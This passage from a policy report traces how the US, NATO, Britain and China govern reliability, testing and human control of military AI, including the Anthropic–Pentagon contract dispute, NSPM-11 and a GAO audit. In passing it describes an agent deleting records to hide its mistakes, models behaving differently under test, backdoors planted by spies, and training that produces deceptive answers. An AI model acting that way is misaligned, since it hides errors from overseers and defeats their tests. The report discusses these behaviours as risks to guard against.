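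Horowitz saw "a lot more continuity here than change" in the memorandum and told Breaking Defense that updating the directive made sense. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) was more worried, and in a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth he questioned whether 90 days allowed enough analysis. He warned that a friendly-fire or civilian-harm incident could lead a host country to restrict American bases or flights, which would give an enemy a reason to cause such an incident by manipulating a hastily fielded weapon. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reported that he also asked whether the Pentagon's new autonomous warfare group had any staff dedicated to preventing civilian harm.

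The deadline passed on 3 September, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published a replacement. Nearly three weeks later, *Winning by the Rules* (Wood and Hamilton, 2026) still described the review under the 2023 text as current practice. Wood and Hamilton argue that a review at the end of development fails for AI because testing can take longer than the supplier needs to build the next version. A defect found that late also forces engineers to redo the versions they have already built on top of it. They propose placing legal and operational advisers inside defence companies from the start of development. This could catch problems early, but companies would be free to ignore the advice, so the advisers could not replace an independent review.

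Congress may make some of the directive's testing rules harder to discard by writing them into law, since the Pentagon can rewrite a directive without Congress. The Senate's defence bill would do this and also require the Pentagon to report incidents involving autonomous weapons, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. The bill had not reached the Senate floor when NOTUS reported this.

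### NATO and Britain

NATO's defence ministers approved six principles in October 2021. They adopted the five American principles with small changes and added lawfulness. The reliability principle requires members to test for robustness, a word the Pentagon had removed from its own version, and allows them to use NATO or national certification procedures. The governability principle includes "appropriate human-machine interaction" and lists deactivation as one possible response to unintended behaviour.

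In October 2022 the ministers created the Data and AI Review Board to turn the principles into practice. Its first job was to write a certification standard that companies and institutions across the alliance could use, which it aimed to finish by the end of 2023. Certification could be effective because buyers can refuse uncertified products, but it requires people and places to do the testing. When NATO revised its AI strategy in July 2024, it still aimed to build an alliance-wide system for testing, evaluation, verification and validation, partly from the test centres of its technology accelerator, DIANA. NATO does not appear to have publicly named any weapon certified under the scheme. National governments own most of the alliance's weapons, so certification would matter only if they agreed to require it.

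Britain has gone further in assigning responsibility to particular people. Its policy paper of June 2022, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, lists five principles, one of which requires AI systems to be "demonstrably reliable, robust and secure". In November 2024 the Ministry of Defence published JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, which sets out how staff must apply the principles. Each major defence organisation must appoint a senior officer for responsible AI, and teams must assess the ethical risks of their projects. The rules are mandatory inside the ministry, but no outside regulator enforces them.

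The British principles require clearly defined means of human control throughout a system's life, but have no separate equivalent of "governable". The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education site, treats both JSP 936 and the NATO principles as current. It summarises the broader British position as "meaningful human control" through "context-appropriate human involvement". Britain therefore uses the word "control", which the Pentagon removed from its directive, but "context-appropriate" leaves a commander nearly as much freedom as the Pentagon's "appropriate".

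### The Political Declaration

The United States tried to spread similar rules through the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*. The State Department presented it in The Hague in February 2023 and revised it that November. By late 2024, nearly 60 countries had endorsed it, but China and Russia had not.

Much of the language in the State Department's declaration comes from the Pentagon. Under the declaration, governments should test military AI within well-defined uses throughout its life and have safeguards such as the ability to deactivate a system that shows unintended behaviour. If a system keeps learning after deployment, they should check that its critical safety features have not got worse. The first version also included a commitment to human control over decisions about using nuclear weapons. The State Department removed this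 commitment in the revision, which made the declaration easier for more governments to endorse but left out the decision where a mistake would do the most damage.

The declaration is not legally binding, and nobody inspects the countries that endorse it. Their representatives met in Maryland in March 2024 and formed working groups, including one on assurance. The United States does not appear to have withdrawn the declaration, but it has since shown less interest in such statements. At a summit on military AI in Spain in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present signed a list of principles, but the United States and China did not.

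### China's position

In December 2021 China submitted a position paper on military AI to a United Nations conference on conventional weapons. It called on governments to make AI safer, more reliable and more controllable, to keep weapons under human control, and to ensure that people could halt them at any time. The last demand is stricter than the American wording. Read literally, it would rule out a missile that nobody can recall after launch, which the Pentagon's directive may allow.

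In a 2022 working paper, China listed five features of the autonomous weapons it considers unacceptable: the weapon is lethal, no human controls it at any point, nobody can terminate its operation, it kills indiscriminately, and it learns by itself in ways that exceed human expectations. On the usual reading, the proposed ban covers only weapons with all five. It would therefore allow a weapon that chose every target itself, as long as someone could switch it off or it did not learn after it was built. Hardly any army would want a weapon with all five features, so the ban would restrict China very little.

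The last feature is nevertheless unusual in a diplomatic text on weapons. A machine that develops abilities its makers did not expect is closer to what alignment researchers worry about than anything in the American or NATO principles, which refer only to "unintended behavior" in general. But the working paper gives no method for detecting such learning.

Writing by Chinese defence experts is better evidence of their concerns. In *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology surveyed dozens of their Chinese-language journal articles. The experts doubted that the Chinese military had good enough data, sensors and networks for AI, and some feared that unreliable systems would make mistakes or escalate a conflict. They were writing for other professionals in China, so they are less likely to have raised these concerns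 for diplomatic advantage. The articles do not show what the military does with such advice.

| Text | Reliability | Testing | Deactivation | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US principles (2020) | Within defined uses | Throughout the system's life | Ability to disengage or deactivate | Internal orders |
| Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Failures reduced to "acceptable levels" | Realistic trials against an adaptive enemy | Clear procedures for operators, plus limits on time and area | Senior review, with exemptions and a waiver |
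| NATO principles (2021) | Within defined uses, including robustness | Throughout the system's life, with certification | One possible response to unintended behaviour | Left to members |
| British principles and JSP 936 | "Demonstrably reliable, robust and secure" | Regular review as systems or contexts change | Defined means of human control | Mandatory within the ministry |
| Political Declaration (2023) | Within defined uses | Throughout the system's life | An example of a safeguard | None |
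| Chinese papers (2021 and 2022) | More reliable and controllable AI | Stronger safety assessment, no method given | People can halt a weapon at any time | None made public |

### Shared motives and shared words

China's leaders have good reasons to want controllable weapons. The army answers to the Communist Party, which wants weapons that follow its orders. A drone that attacked the wrong ship in the Taiwan Strait could also start a war when Beijing didn't want one. American leaders have the same reason to avoid an accidental war. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, which suggests that each government saw some benefit in the other's restraint.

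But neither side wants the other's weapons to be more reliable in every sense. The Pentagon benefits if a Chinese drone stays inside its patrol area, stops when told to and does not mistake an airliner for a bomber, but not if it gets better at finding American trucks. Both governments therefore share an interest in preventing accidents and keeping control, and both have a reason to keep methods that improve accuracy secret. Some methods both prevent accidents and improve accuracy. A technique for finding out what a weapon's image recogniser has learned can stop the weapon from attacking tractors and also make it better at attacking trucks.

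Public statements are weak evidence of how much the United States or China will give up for responsible military AI. China endorsed a general call for responsible military AI in The Hague in 2023 but not the more detailed document that about 60 countries, including the United States, supported in Seoul the next year. The Pentagon publishes its testing manuals, so outsiders can see what it tells its programmes to do, but China's military publishes nothing comparable. A decision to delay a weapon because it failed a safety test would be stronger evidence, but both countries keep such decisions secret.

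## 2024 to 2026: General-purpose models enter military service

Governments wrote most of these principles with single-purpose systems in mind, such as a drone that finds trucks. But the American military was also adopting general-purpose language models, which companies build mainly for civilian customers. Staff use them to summarise reports, write code and sort intelligence. According to NOTUS, models such as Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT can help troops identify likely targets, and Claude reportedly helped organise 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran. Early in that war, American forces mistakenly struck a girls' school that was listed as a military facility in reportedly outdated data. The NOTUS report does not show that a model caused the mistake, but a model that uses outdated data can pass on its errors.

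A model that suggests targets to a planner is not an autonomous weapon, because a person still selects the target. Directive 3000.09 therefore does not require senior review of it, and the Pentagon's 2025 guidebook on testing autonomous systems excludes such decision aids. The rules for these models came from presidential memoranda, a Pentagon strategy and contracts with the companies.

### National Security Memorandum 25

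President Biden signed National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25) in October 2024. AGORA's *National Security Memorandum on AI* provides an unofficial copy of the text and its full title, which includes both harnessing AI for national security and fostering AI's "Safety, Security, and Trustworthiness". Under the memorandum, agencies were to make more use of frontier models, and the AI Safety Institute, then a new office in the Department of Commerce, became AI companies' main contact for voluntary testing.

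Within 180 days, the institute had to seek early access to at least two frontier models and test them before release. Testers were to examine whether a model could help someone carry out cyberattacks or make biological or chemical weapons, and whether it could act maliciously by itself or automate the development of other models that could.

The last two tests come closer to addressing catastrophic misalignment than anything in the Pentagon's weapons rules. But they measure what a model can do, and a model that can act maliciously may have no tendency to do so. They are still useful because a model that cannot do serious harm by itself is safe in this respect, whatever its goals.

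NSM-25 also directed agencies that fund research to prioritize AI safety, and it named interpretability and formal methods as possible subjects. A companion framework banned some uses, such as removing people from decisions about launching nuclear weapons, and required agencies to assess the risks of "high-impact" uses and test them in realistic conditions. Both documents rested on the president's authority, and President Trump rescinded the memorandum and its associated guidance 19 months later.

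### The AI Action Plan

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, argued that developers know in general how language models work but often cannot explain why a model gave a particular answer. This makes models hard to predict, and therefore hard to use in defence and other work where lives are at stake. The plan called for breakthroughs in interpretability, control and robustness, and ordered the DARPA programme that became AI Forge. It also called for the government's next research plan to prioritise these three subjects, and for a hackathon in which academics would look for weaknesses in AI systems.

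No other official text argues so directly that military demand for reliable AI could help alignment research. Alignment researchers also want to know why a model gave an answer, and the plan offers a military reason to find out. But the plan supports this research because it would let the United States use AI more fully in national security. An official who follows that reasoning has a motive to stop funding it once commanders are willing to use the models. That might happen long before researchers can tell whether a model is hiding something, particularly if its explanations are convincing but wrong.

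### The January 2026 strategy

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's strategy of 9 January 2026 aimed to make the armed forces "AI-first", NOTUS reported. It required the Pentagon's AI office to get the newest models to troops within 30 days of public release, and made this a main criterion for choosing suppliers. It listed testing and certification among the processes that could block fast adoption, and set up a board that can waive requirements not set by statute.

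The strategy also says the Pentagon must accept that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment". It does not define alignment, which could mean that models do what people intend or that offices agree on a plan. If it means the first, the Pentagon considered misalignment and decided to tolerate some of it.

That decision is sensible for many uses. Suppose a model drafts supply orders and gets one in 50 wrong. Clerks catch most of the errors, the rest send a few pallets to the wrong place, and waiting a year for a better model would do more harm. The comparison is much harder for an AI agent that can run commands on a classified network, because one bad action could do more harm than all the misdirected pallets together. The strategy doesn't estimate either risk, and it applies a single comparison to all uses.

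The 30-day target also leaves little time for testing. If a drone flew ten times a day for a month without an error, testers could rule out only error rates above about 1%. They can run a language model far more often, but they first have to choose which of its many possible tasks to test, and the next version may arrive before they finish.

The strategy's best-known instruction was to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days. Companies usually publish policies that forbid certain uses of their models, and the Pentagon wanted no such limits on lawful military work.

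This fits badly with the Pentagon's 2020 principle that testers should check AI within well-defined uses, because a use can be lawful without anyone having tested the model for it. The Pentagon could still define narrower uses after signing the contract, but then its own testers would have to find the limits, and its operational test manual does not yet cover generative AI.

### Anthropic's two limits

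The rule led to a dispute with Anthropic, which had signed a $200 million Pentagon contract in July 2025. The company had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and for "mass surveillance of Americans", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises the later court opinion. On 24 February 2026 Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave him until 27 February to accept all lawful uses. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

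Amodei's public statement that day gave different reasons for the two limits. He objected to mass surveillance on principle, arguing that AI can assemble scattered, individually harmless data into a detailed picture of a person's life, and that the law had not caught up. His objection to fully autonomous weapons was mainly about reliability. He supported the partly autonomous weapons used in Ukraine and thought fully autonomous ones might prove critical to national defence, but he said current frontier models were not reliable enough to run them. He added that Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on research to improve reliability, and that the Pentagon had not accepted.

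Amodei published no failure rates, so his statement alone does not show how unreliable Claude would be. But under Directive 3000.09, anyone who wants to field an autonomous weapon must show that it works, and there was no public evidence that a language model could choose targets safely by itself. The gap in the Pentagon's test manual also supports Amodei's limit as a temporary measure until someone develops the tests.

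### The Pentagon's case

Pentagon officials replied that they had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that operate without human involvement. They said existing law and policy covered both, and that a supplier should not decide how the military uses a lawful product.

One argument for their position is that military users need to know beforehand that their software will work. Suppose a ship's crew uses software built on Claude to sort incoming missiles, and in a large attack wants it to assign interceptors automatically. The crew has about a minute, which is too little time to ask Anthropic's lawyers whether this counts as "lethal autonomous warfare". Another argument is that voters can remove a president who misuses weapons, but not a company's chief executive.

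The claim that existing rules were sufficient is weaker. American policy does not forbid autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon can rewrite Directive 3000.09 on its own at any time. It was asking Anthropic to rely on that directive instead of a contractual limit, which neither party could change without the other's consent.

Officials could have accepted Anthropic's technical warning but rejected its veto. An aircraft manufacturer states the speed at which the wings may fail, and an air force that flies faster does so at its own risk. Anthropic could similarly have stated which uses it had tested and which it considered unsafe. This would not have satisfied the company, because civilians would bear much of the risk, but commanders would have had the information.

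### The measures and the rulings

The Pentagon had threatened either to compel Anthropic to supply Claude under the Defense Production Act or to declare the company a supply-chain risk. Amodei pointed out that the first threat treated Claude as essential to national security and the second as a danger. About an hour before the deadline on 27 February, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. After the deadline, Hegseth announced that the Pentagon would treat the company as a supply-chain risk. On 3 March he formally determined that using Claude in the Pentagon's systems "presents a significant supply chain risk". Three days later the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, by early September. The Arms Control Association called the measures against a prominent American technology company unprecedented.

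OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours of the deadline and published part of the contract. The Pentagon may use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes, but not to direct autonomous weapons independently where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. OpenAI also said it would run the models only in the cloud, so that they could not operate on board a weapon, and would keep its own safeguards.

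The contract cites the 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 by its date, and OpenAI argued that those rules would therefore still apply if the Pentagon changed them. But the 2023 directive does not require a person to approve each target, so OpenAI's limit may rule out much less than Anthropic's would have. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight AI companies to use their products on its classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*.

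Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. A federal judge in San Francisco suspended the government's measures in March. In August she ruled that the Pentagon had illegally punished the company for criticising its views on the use of AI (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

The other case concerned a 2018 law on the security of government purchases. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon, with Judge Karen Henderson dissenting. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop the model from doing work the Pentagon considered authorised and necessary. The court based its ruling on Anthropic's power over Claude, so it did not have to decide whether Claude was reliable enough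 to choose targets.

This left Anthropic excluded under one law after it defeated the designation under the other. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) says that the appeals panel delayed the effect of its decision. The delay probably made little practical difference, since the same court had refused in April to suspend the exclusion while it considered the case. Anthropic said it was considering all options, including further review.

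The dispute may have made other companies less willing to write limits based on technical doubts into their contracts, because they saw a supplier that insisted on such a limit lose its Pentagon business. They can still tell the Pentagon privately that a model is unfit for a task, and the Pentagon has its own reasons to listen.

### What NSPM-11 orders

On 5 June 2026, Trump signed NSPM-11, the memorandum that replaced NSM-25. It groups its policy under adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes it as a shift in priority from cautious governance to fast adoption, but former Pentagon official Michael Horowitz saw more continuity than change. NSPM-11 does keep the vocabulary of testing, human accountability and safety research, though its deadlines suggest that fast adoption now comes first. Agencies had 120 days to change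 their purchasing so that they could bring in the most advanced models quickly, while the order to prioritize research on reliability, robustness, steerability and controllability has no deadline, lead agency or budget.

The research must also serve "mission requirements, including constitutional protections". This is broad enough to include alignment, because an AI agent with its own goals would serve any mission poorly. It would also allow an agency to spend the whole amount on improving drones' vision in fog.

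NSPM-11 also changes who does the testing. NSM-25 relied on the Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute, which the Trump administration has since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. NSPM-11 does not mention the centre and is not addressed to the secretary of commerce. It directs the Pentagon, acting through the National Security Agency, and the director of national intelligence to write standard test methods. These agencies know military needs better, but they are used to working in secret, and the centre is easier for civilian researchers to work with.

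### Two meanings of assurance

NSPM-11 uses "assurance" in two senses. The first is the usual engineering one, that AI should be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, with tests to prove it. The second is independence from suppliers. Agencies must use contracts or other means to prevent any company or adversary from disabling or altering a system without the government's approval.

| Situation | For reliability | For independence from suppliers |
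|---|---|---|
| A company updates a model without telling anyone | Bad: the old test results may no longer apply | Forbidden |
| A spy plants a backdoor in a model | Bad: the model may fail on a signal | Forbidden |
| A company finds a dangerous fault and wants to withdraw the model | Good, if troops have a substitute | Needs government approval |
| A company trains a model to refuse tasks it has not been tested for | Good, if the refusals are accurate | May count as preventing use |
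| The military retrains a model itself | Needs new tests | Allowed |

In the first two situations, the meanings support each other. Test results describe the version tested, so a rule against secret changes keeps the evidence valid. The rule also gives agencies a reason to keep records of each version and check that the model in service is the one they approved. The same checks would help catch a misaligned AI agent that had altered its own settings or another model's.

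Buying from several suppliers can also make it easier to switch off a faulty model. NSPM-11 criticises earlier administrations for depending on single suppliers and orders agencies to use several. If a headquarters plans every operation with one model, staff will be reluctant to turn it off on a suspicion. If they have a second model from another company, they can stop using the first while engineers investigate. This works less well if both models have the same fault, which is possible because companies train them on similar data by similar methods.

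The conflict is most serious when a company discovers a fault. Suppose an agent deletes records to hide its mistakes in one task out of 10,000, and agencies give it 50,000 tasks a day. If officials take ten days to approve a correction, the agent will delete records about 50 more times. But a sudden shutdown during a battle could kill people. Agencies could resolve much of this conflict by agreeing with companies in advance on emergency procedures that require a company to report a fault at once and allow it to make certain kinds of correction immediately. NSPM-11 allows such agreements but does not require them.

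A contract also cannot remove a company's ability to turn off a model that it runs on its own servers. To remove that ability, the government would have to hold a copy of the model and run it on its own computers. The company would then see less of how the model behaves and might miss faults that appear only in military use. It would also find it harder to learn anything that helps its civilian models, which would weaken the spillover. Agencies could offset this loss by reporting faults to the company, but secrecy would often prevent them from doing so.

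Refusals are the hardest case. Developers train models to decline some requests, and this training is part of what makes a model steerable. NSPM-11 defines steerability in terms of "a given set of objectives" but doesn't specify who gives them. Shaping a model's behaviour counts as assurance when the Pentagon does it, but the Pentagon may regard the same work by Anthropic as a supply-chain risk, and the appeals court accepted that fear as reasonable. A commander in the middle of an operation would struggle to distinguish a model that refuses to pick targets because its developer considers it unreliable from one that a saboteur has trained to fail.

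The military could retrain models to remove the refusals, but retraining can also change behavior it was not meant to change. Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues found in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that training a language model to write insecure code also made it give malicious or deceptive answers to unrelated questions. Removing refusals is a different kind of training and might not have this effect. Still, the result is a reason to test a retrained model as fully as a new one.

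The clause on cancelling contracts reinforces the second meaning. Agencies must end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policy. Since that policy also requires AI to be reliable and steerable, the clause could in principle apply to a company that kept delivering unreliable models. But the memorandum sets no threshold for this, and it is much easier to establish that a company refused a contract term. Agency heads may grant exceptions of up to a year, including for testing, so the government could still test an excluded company's models.

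### The order to rewrite Directive 3000.09

In NSPM-11, Trump ordered a new version of Directive 3000.09 to ensure the "deliberate adoption of AI systems that respect the chain of command". After the Anthropic dispute, this probably means above all that no supplier may block a commander's use of a weapon. Taken literally, it also describes something alignment researchers want, an AI system that accepts orders and correction from the right people. The new directive could require testing for this, for example by checking whether an AI agent still obeys a stop order when stopping would make it fail its task.

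The Pentagon does not appear to have published the update by early December, three months after it was due, though it may have issued an unreleased version. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), a law firm note, warned that the update could radically change the American approach. Horowitz was less worried and told NOTUS that he trusted the military to prioritise reliability in its weapons. His argument is stronger for missiles, because crews can see them fail, than for language models, whose errors may look like competent staff work.

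A Pentagon official told NOTUS that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop". That is inaccurate, because the directive's senior review exists to approve weapons that choose their own targets. If the new version required an operator to approve each attack, it would be much stricter than the old one.

Meanwhile the Pentagon is reorganising to field more of these weapons. On 30 September Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the services' drone efforts together. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo of 30 November that sets a target of 1 October 2027 for the command to begin operating. The milestones Vincent lists cover guidance for the services, careers in robotics, new purchasing powers and the choice of a commander, but not testing. According to the memo,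 Hegseth can delegate his existing authorities if Congress does not pass the necessary legislation.

### The Coons-Reed bill

Congress could set limits that the Pentagon cannot rewrite. In June 2026 the Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed introduced the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), which would turn much of Directive 3000.09 into law. The bill begins by making it Pentagon policy to "maximize uses of autonomy and artificial intelligence capabilities" as far as practicable, with continuous and rigorous human oversight.

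The bill keeps a review before development and another before fielding, but the under secretary for research and engineering would conduct both, consulting the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs for the second. The directive requires three officials to approve. A single reviewer is faster, but this under secretary is also responsible for promoting new technology, and the under secretary for policy would lose the power to object.

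The bill is stricter in other respects. Each approval would expire after three years, so a weapon could not stay approved indefinitely on the basis of old tests, although a substantially similar variant would count as approved. The review would cover "artificial intelligence capabilities" as well as weapons. It might therefore also cover the models that help planners, but this is unclear because the exceptions include autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems". Operators would have to be able to detect unintended behaviour and deactivate a system that showed it. The Pentagon's director of operational testing would have to ensure that every covered system underwent realistic trials, with analysis of "unanticipated emergent behavior".

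The bill would forbid using AI to decide whether to launch a nuclear weapon. It would also restrict AI surveillance of people in the United States and forbid autonomous weapons from using lethal force without "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase that remains ambiguous. The directive's exemption for supervised defensive systems like Patriot and Aegis would remain.

One exception would let the defence secretary allow a weapon that nobody continuously monitors if a review found it safer and more reliable than supervised alternatives, so greater reliability could lead to less supervision. The secretary would have to notify the congressional defence committees, any of which could block the exemption by objecting within 30 days. The rule makes sense for a weapon whose errors testers can count, but a good test record would be a poor reason to stop monitoring a system that might behave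 differently when it recognises a test.

### The 2027 defence bill

The Republican majority on the Senate Armed Services Committee included most of the Coons-Reed text in its draft of the annual defence bill, according to the Arms Control Association. The committee's version calls for ways to intervene in or terminate an attack, manual control if the system fails, and records of how a weapon selected its targets. It would also create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. This could be the most useful provision for research on misalignment, because a weapon or model may behave strangely many times before it causes serious harm. The repository's value would depend on whether units reported honestly and whether anyone outside the Pentagon could read the reports. The testing duties would fall on an office whose budget the Pentagon has proposed to cut by two-thirds.

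The House version is shorter and sets fewer requirements itself. It would require the Pentagon to update its directive and consider many of the same issues. If this version prevailed, the Pentagon would still write the rules and could later weaken them.

The House passed its bill by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July, with an unrelated measure on voter eligibility attached. The Senate committee had approved its version by 18 votes to 9 in June, but on 14 July a vote to limit debate on taking up the bill won only 50 of the 60 votes it needed, with 46 against, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026). The last action listed in LegiScan's *US SB4784* (2026) is another motion to take up the bill, on 27 July. The two chambers do not appear to have published a compromise text by early December. Since the 1970s Congress has enacted the defence bill an average of 45 days after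 the fiscal year begins on 1 October, which this year would have been mid-November.

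## 2025 and 2026: What the Pentagon spends on testing and what auditors found

The first condition for military demand to lower misalignment risk is that it produces money and staff. The Pentagon's independent test office lost most of its civilian posts in 2025, and the Trump administration wants to cut the office's 2027 budget by two-thirds. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has examined the effects and how the Pentagon applies its own principles for responsible AI.

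### The test office loses most of its posts

On 27 May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, which judges whether new weapons work, to cut its authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30. Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that he also ended the office's contractor support within seven days and projected savings of $300 million a year. The office later regained some posts, and GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) lists a total of 45 in January 2026, 64% below the original number. These figures exclude military staff.

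Hegseth's official reason was that the office performed "redundant, nonessential, non-statutory functions" and slowed the delivery of good weapons to troops, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'* reported. He cited an internal review, but members of the two armed services committees complained in an August 2026 letter that the Pentagon had still not given Congress any analysis to justify the decision (Office of Senator Warren, 2026).

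The office also oversees fewer programmes. The number fell from 265 in 2024 to 173 in 2025, after staying between 237 and 266 for four years. The staff cuts may not explain the whole drop, because some programmes had finished testing, merged with others or ended. Even with the shorter list, the number of programmes per civilian post rose from about two to nearly four.

The staff who assess individual programmes told GAO that they now had more programmes to cover, or had programmes in fields they didn't know well. They were particularly short of expertise in electronic warfare, which includes the kind of jamming that made Altius drones miss their targets in Ukraine. They also lost access to the central store of test data for about two months, because a contractor managed it. Hegseth also abolished the office's senior deputy director posts. The deputies' rank, roughly equal to a two-star general's,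 had helped them deal with the military officials who buy weapons.

The reorganisation eliminated a directorate for strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies, while new units for cyber and space recovered faster than most of the office. The directorate probably mattered more for AI than its size suggests, because the office's test manual for AI still leaves out generative models and reinforcement learning, and someone has to develop methods for testing them.

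GAO concluded that the cuts raised the risk of troops receiving weapons with "undocumented shortfalls", but it did not identify any such weapon. That is only mildly reassuring, since an office with fewer testers will also document fewer faults. Outsiders can also check less, because the Pentagon had removed all of the office's unclassified annual reports from its website by 31 July 2026, according to the lawmakers' letter. *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026) reported that the Pentagon defended the cuts as a way to save money.

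### Fast-track programmes

The Pentagon increasingly buys weapons through the "middle tier of acquisition", a route for developing a prototype or fielding a weapon within five years by skipping some of the usual steps. In 2024 Congress gave the test office $10.6 million to oversee more of these programmes. In February 2026 the office had 15 of the roughly 110 active programmes on its oversight list.

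The Army, Navy and Air Force may still test the other programmes, because they have their own test agencies. But nobody outside the service that wants the weapon has to approve the plan for its operational tests or report the results to Congress. Some of the test office's staff feared that the services could choose the fast route partly to avoid tests that the law would otherwise require. The office's legal duties do not explicitly include these programmes, and GAO suggested that Congress consider adding them. Drones and software suit a fast route because their designs change quickly, so many AI projects could end up outside the office's oversight.

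Fast-track programmes are also large, and many start with unproven technology. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) found that the Pentagon planned to invest at least $49 billion in 23 of the most expensive ones. Of 40 programmes that took this route between 2018 and 2025, 18 began with immature technologies, which roughly means that engineers had not yet shown them to work in realistic conditions. The Pentagon agreed with GAO that programmes should start with mature technologies or develop the immature ones separately.

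### The AI office moves under the research chief

The Pentagon's AI office, CDAO, used to report directly to the deputy secretary of defense. On 14 August 2025 Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg placed it under the under secretary for research and engineering. He said this would unify AI strategy and development and speed up delivery.

The Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025) calls the move "an effective demotion". Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led the CDAO's predecessor, thought the armed forces would take it as a sign that AI was not a priority. Supporters expected the opposite, since the office would now be alongside the engineers who develop new weapons.

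Shanahan's worry has a precedent. Officials said that the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the military, had less influence when it reported to the same under secretary, and Congress eventually ordered it to report to the secretary. The move could help or hurt assurance. Testers might join projects earlier, when faults are cheaper to fix, but their boss's main job is to deliver new technology, and they can no longer go directly to that person's superior.

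### What GAO found about responsible AI

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* of October 2026 is the fullest public account of whether the Pentagon carries out its principles. Over two years, the auditors read Pentagon documents, interviewed officials and surveyed ten parts of the department about one AI project each. The ten were the Army, Navy, Air Force, Space Force, Marine Corps, Special Operations Command, Cyber Command, two intelligence agencies and an agency that counters weapons of mass destruction. Their projects included automatic target recognition and AI agents.

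According to the department's own records, 29 of the 64 tasks in the Pentagon's plan for responsible AI were unfinished in April 2026, nearly four years after it adopted the plan. The CDAO division in charge of the work had permission from 2023 to employ ten people, including an AI ethicist, but only three of the posts were filled in February 2026. Officials told GAO that the division was unlikely to fill the rest while the department restructured it.

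A council where parts of the Pentagon discuss responsible AI did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials said they had been busy with other work, some of it on AI safeguards, such as a toolkit for generative AI. According to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), officials told GAO that because of the gap, the Joint Staff had trouble coordinating work on the plan and the Air Force struggled to learn what other services were doing while it set up its own oversight. The council meets again, but it still has no charter setting out who does what or how often it should meet.

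The survey, which GAO ran from June to August 2025, gave a mixed picture:

| Question about the project | Answers from ten respondents |
|---|---|
| Do any of its requirements match the department's responsible-AI tenets? | Four said none did |
| Will anyone continuously monitor its outputs once it is in use? | Seven said yes, three didn't know |
| Has your office identified risks in operational use? | Six said yes, four said no |
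| Has your organisation set up an oversight body in its guidance, or begun to? | Nine had |
| Has it set up oversight activities in its guidance, or begun to? | Seven had |

The tenets are six broad, non-binding aims from a 2021 memo, including real-time monitoring. Alissa Czyz, who directed the study, told NPR (*The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, 2026) that the department had signaled that the memo "should be implemented", and that some of the projects were at an early stage.

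A system can meet all its requirements and still be unsafe to use if they leave out reliability or monitoring. This makes the lack of matching requirements in four projects worrying, especially for those furthest along, because adding a requirement to a finished system is harder and more expensive than adding one to an early design.

The answers about monitoring are harder to interpret, because a respondent who doesn't know whether anyone will monitor a system may work in a different office from the person responsible for monitoring it. But testing before use cannot rule out rare errors, so a project that has not decided who will watch for them lacks an important protection. Every system of this kind carries risks, so the six respondents who had identified some may be more careful than the four who had not.

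### How much a sample of ten can support

CDAO officials counted 378 AI projects in February 2026 and thought the real number was probably higher, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). GAO warned that the ten use cases it reviewed could not show how common any problem was across the department.

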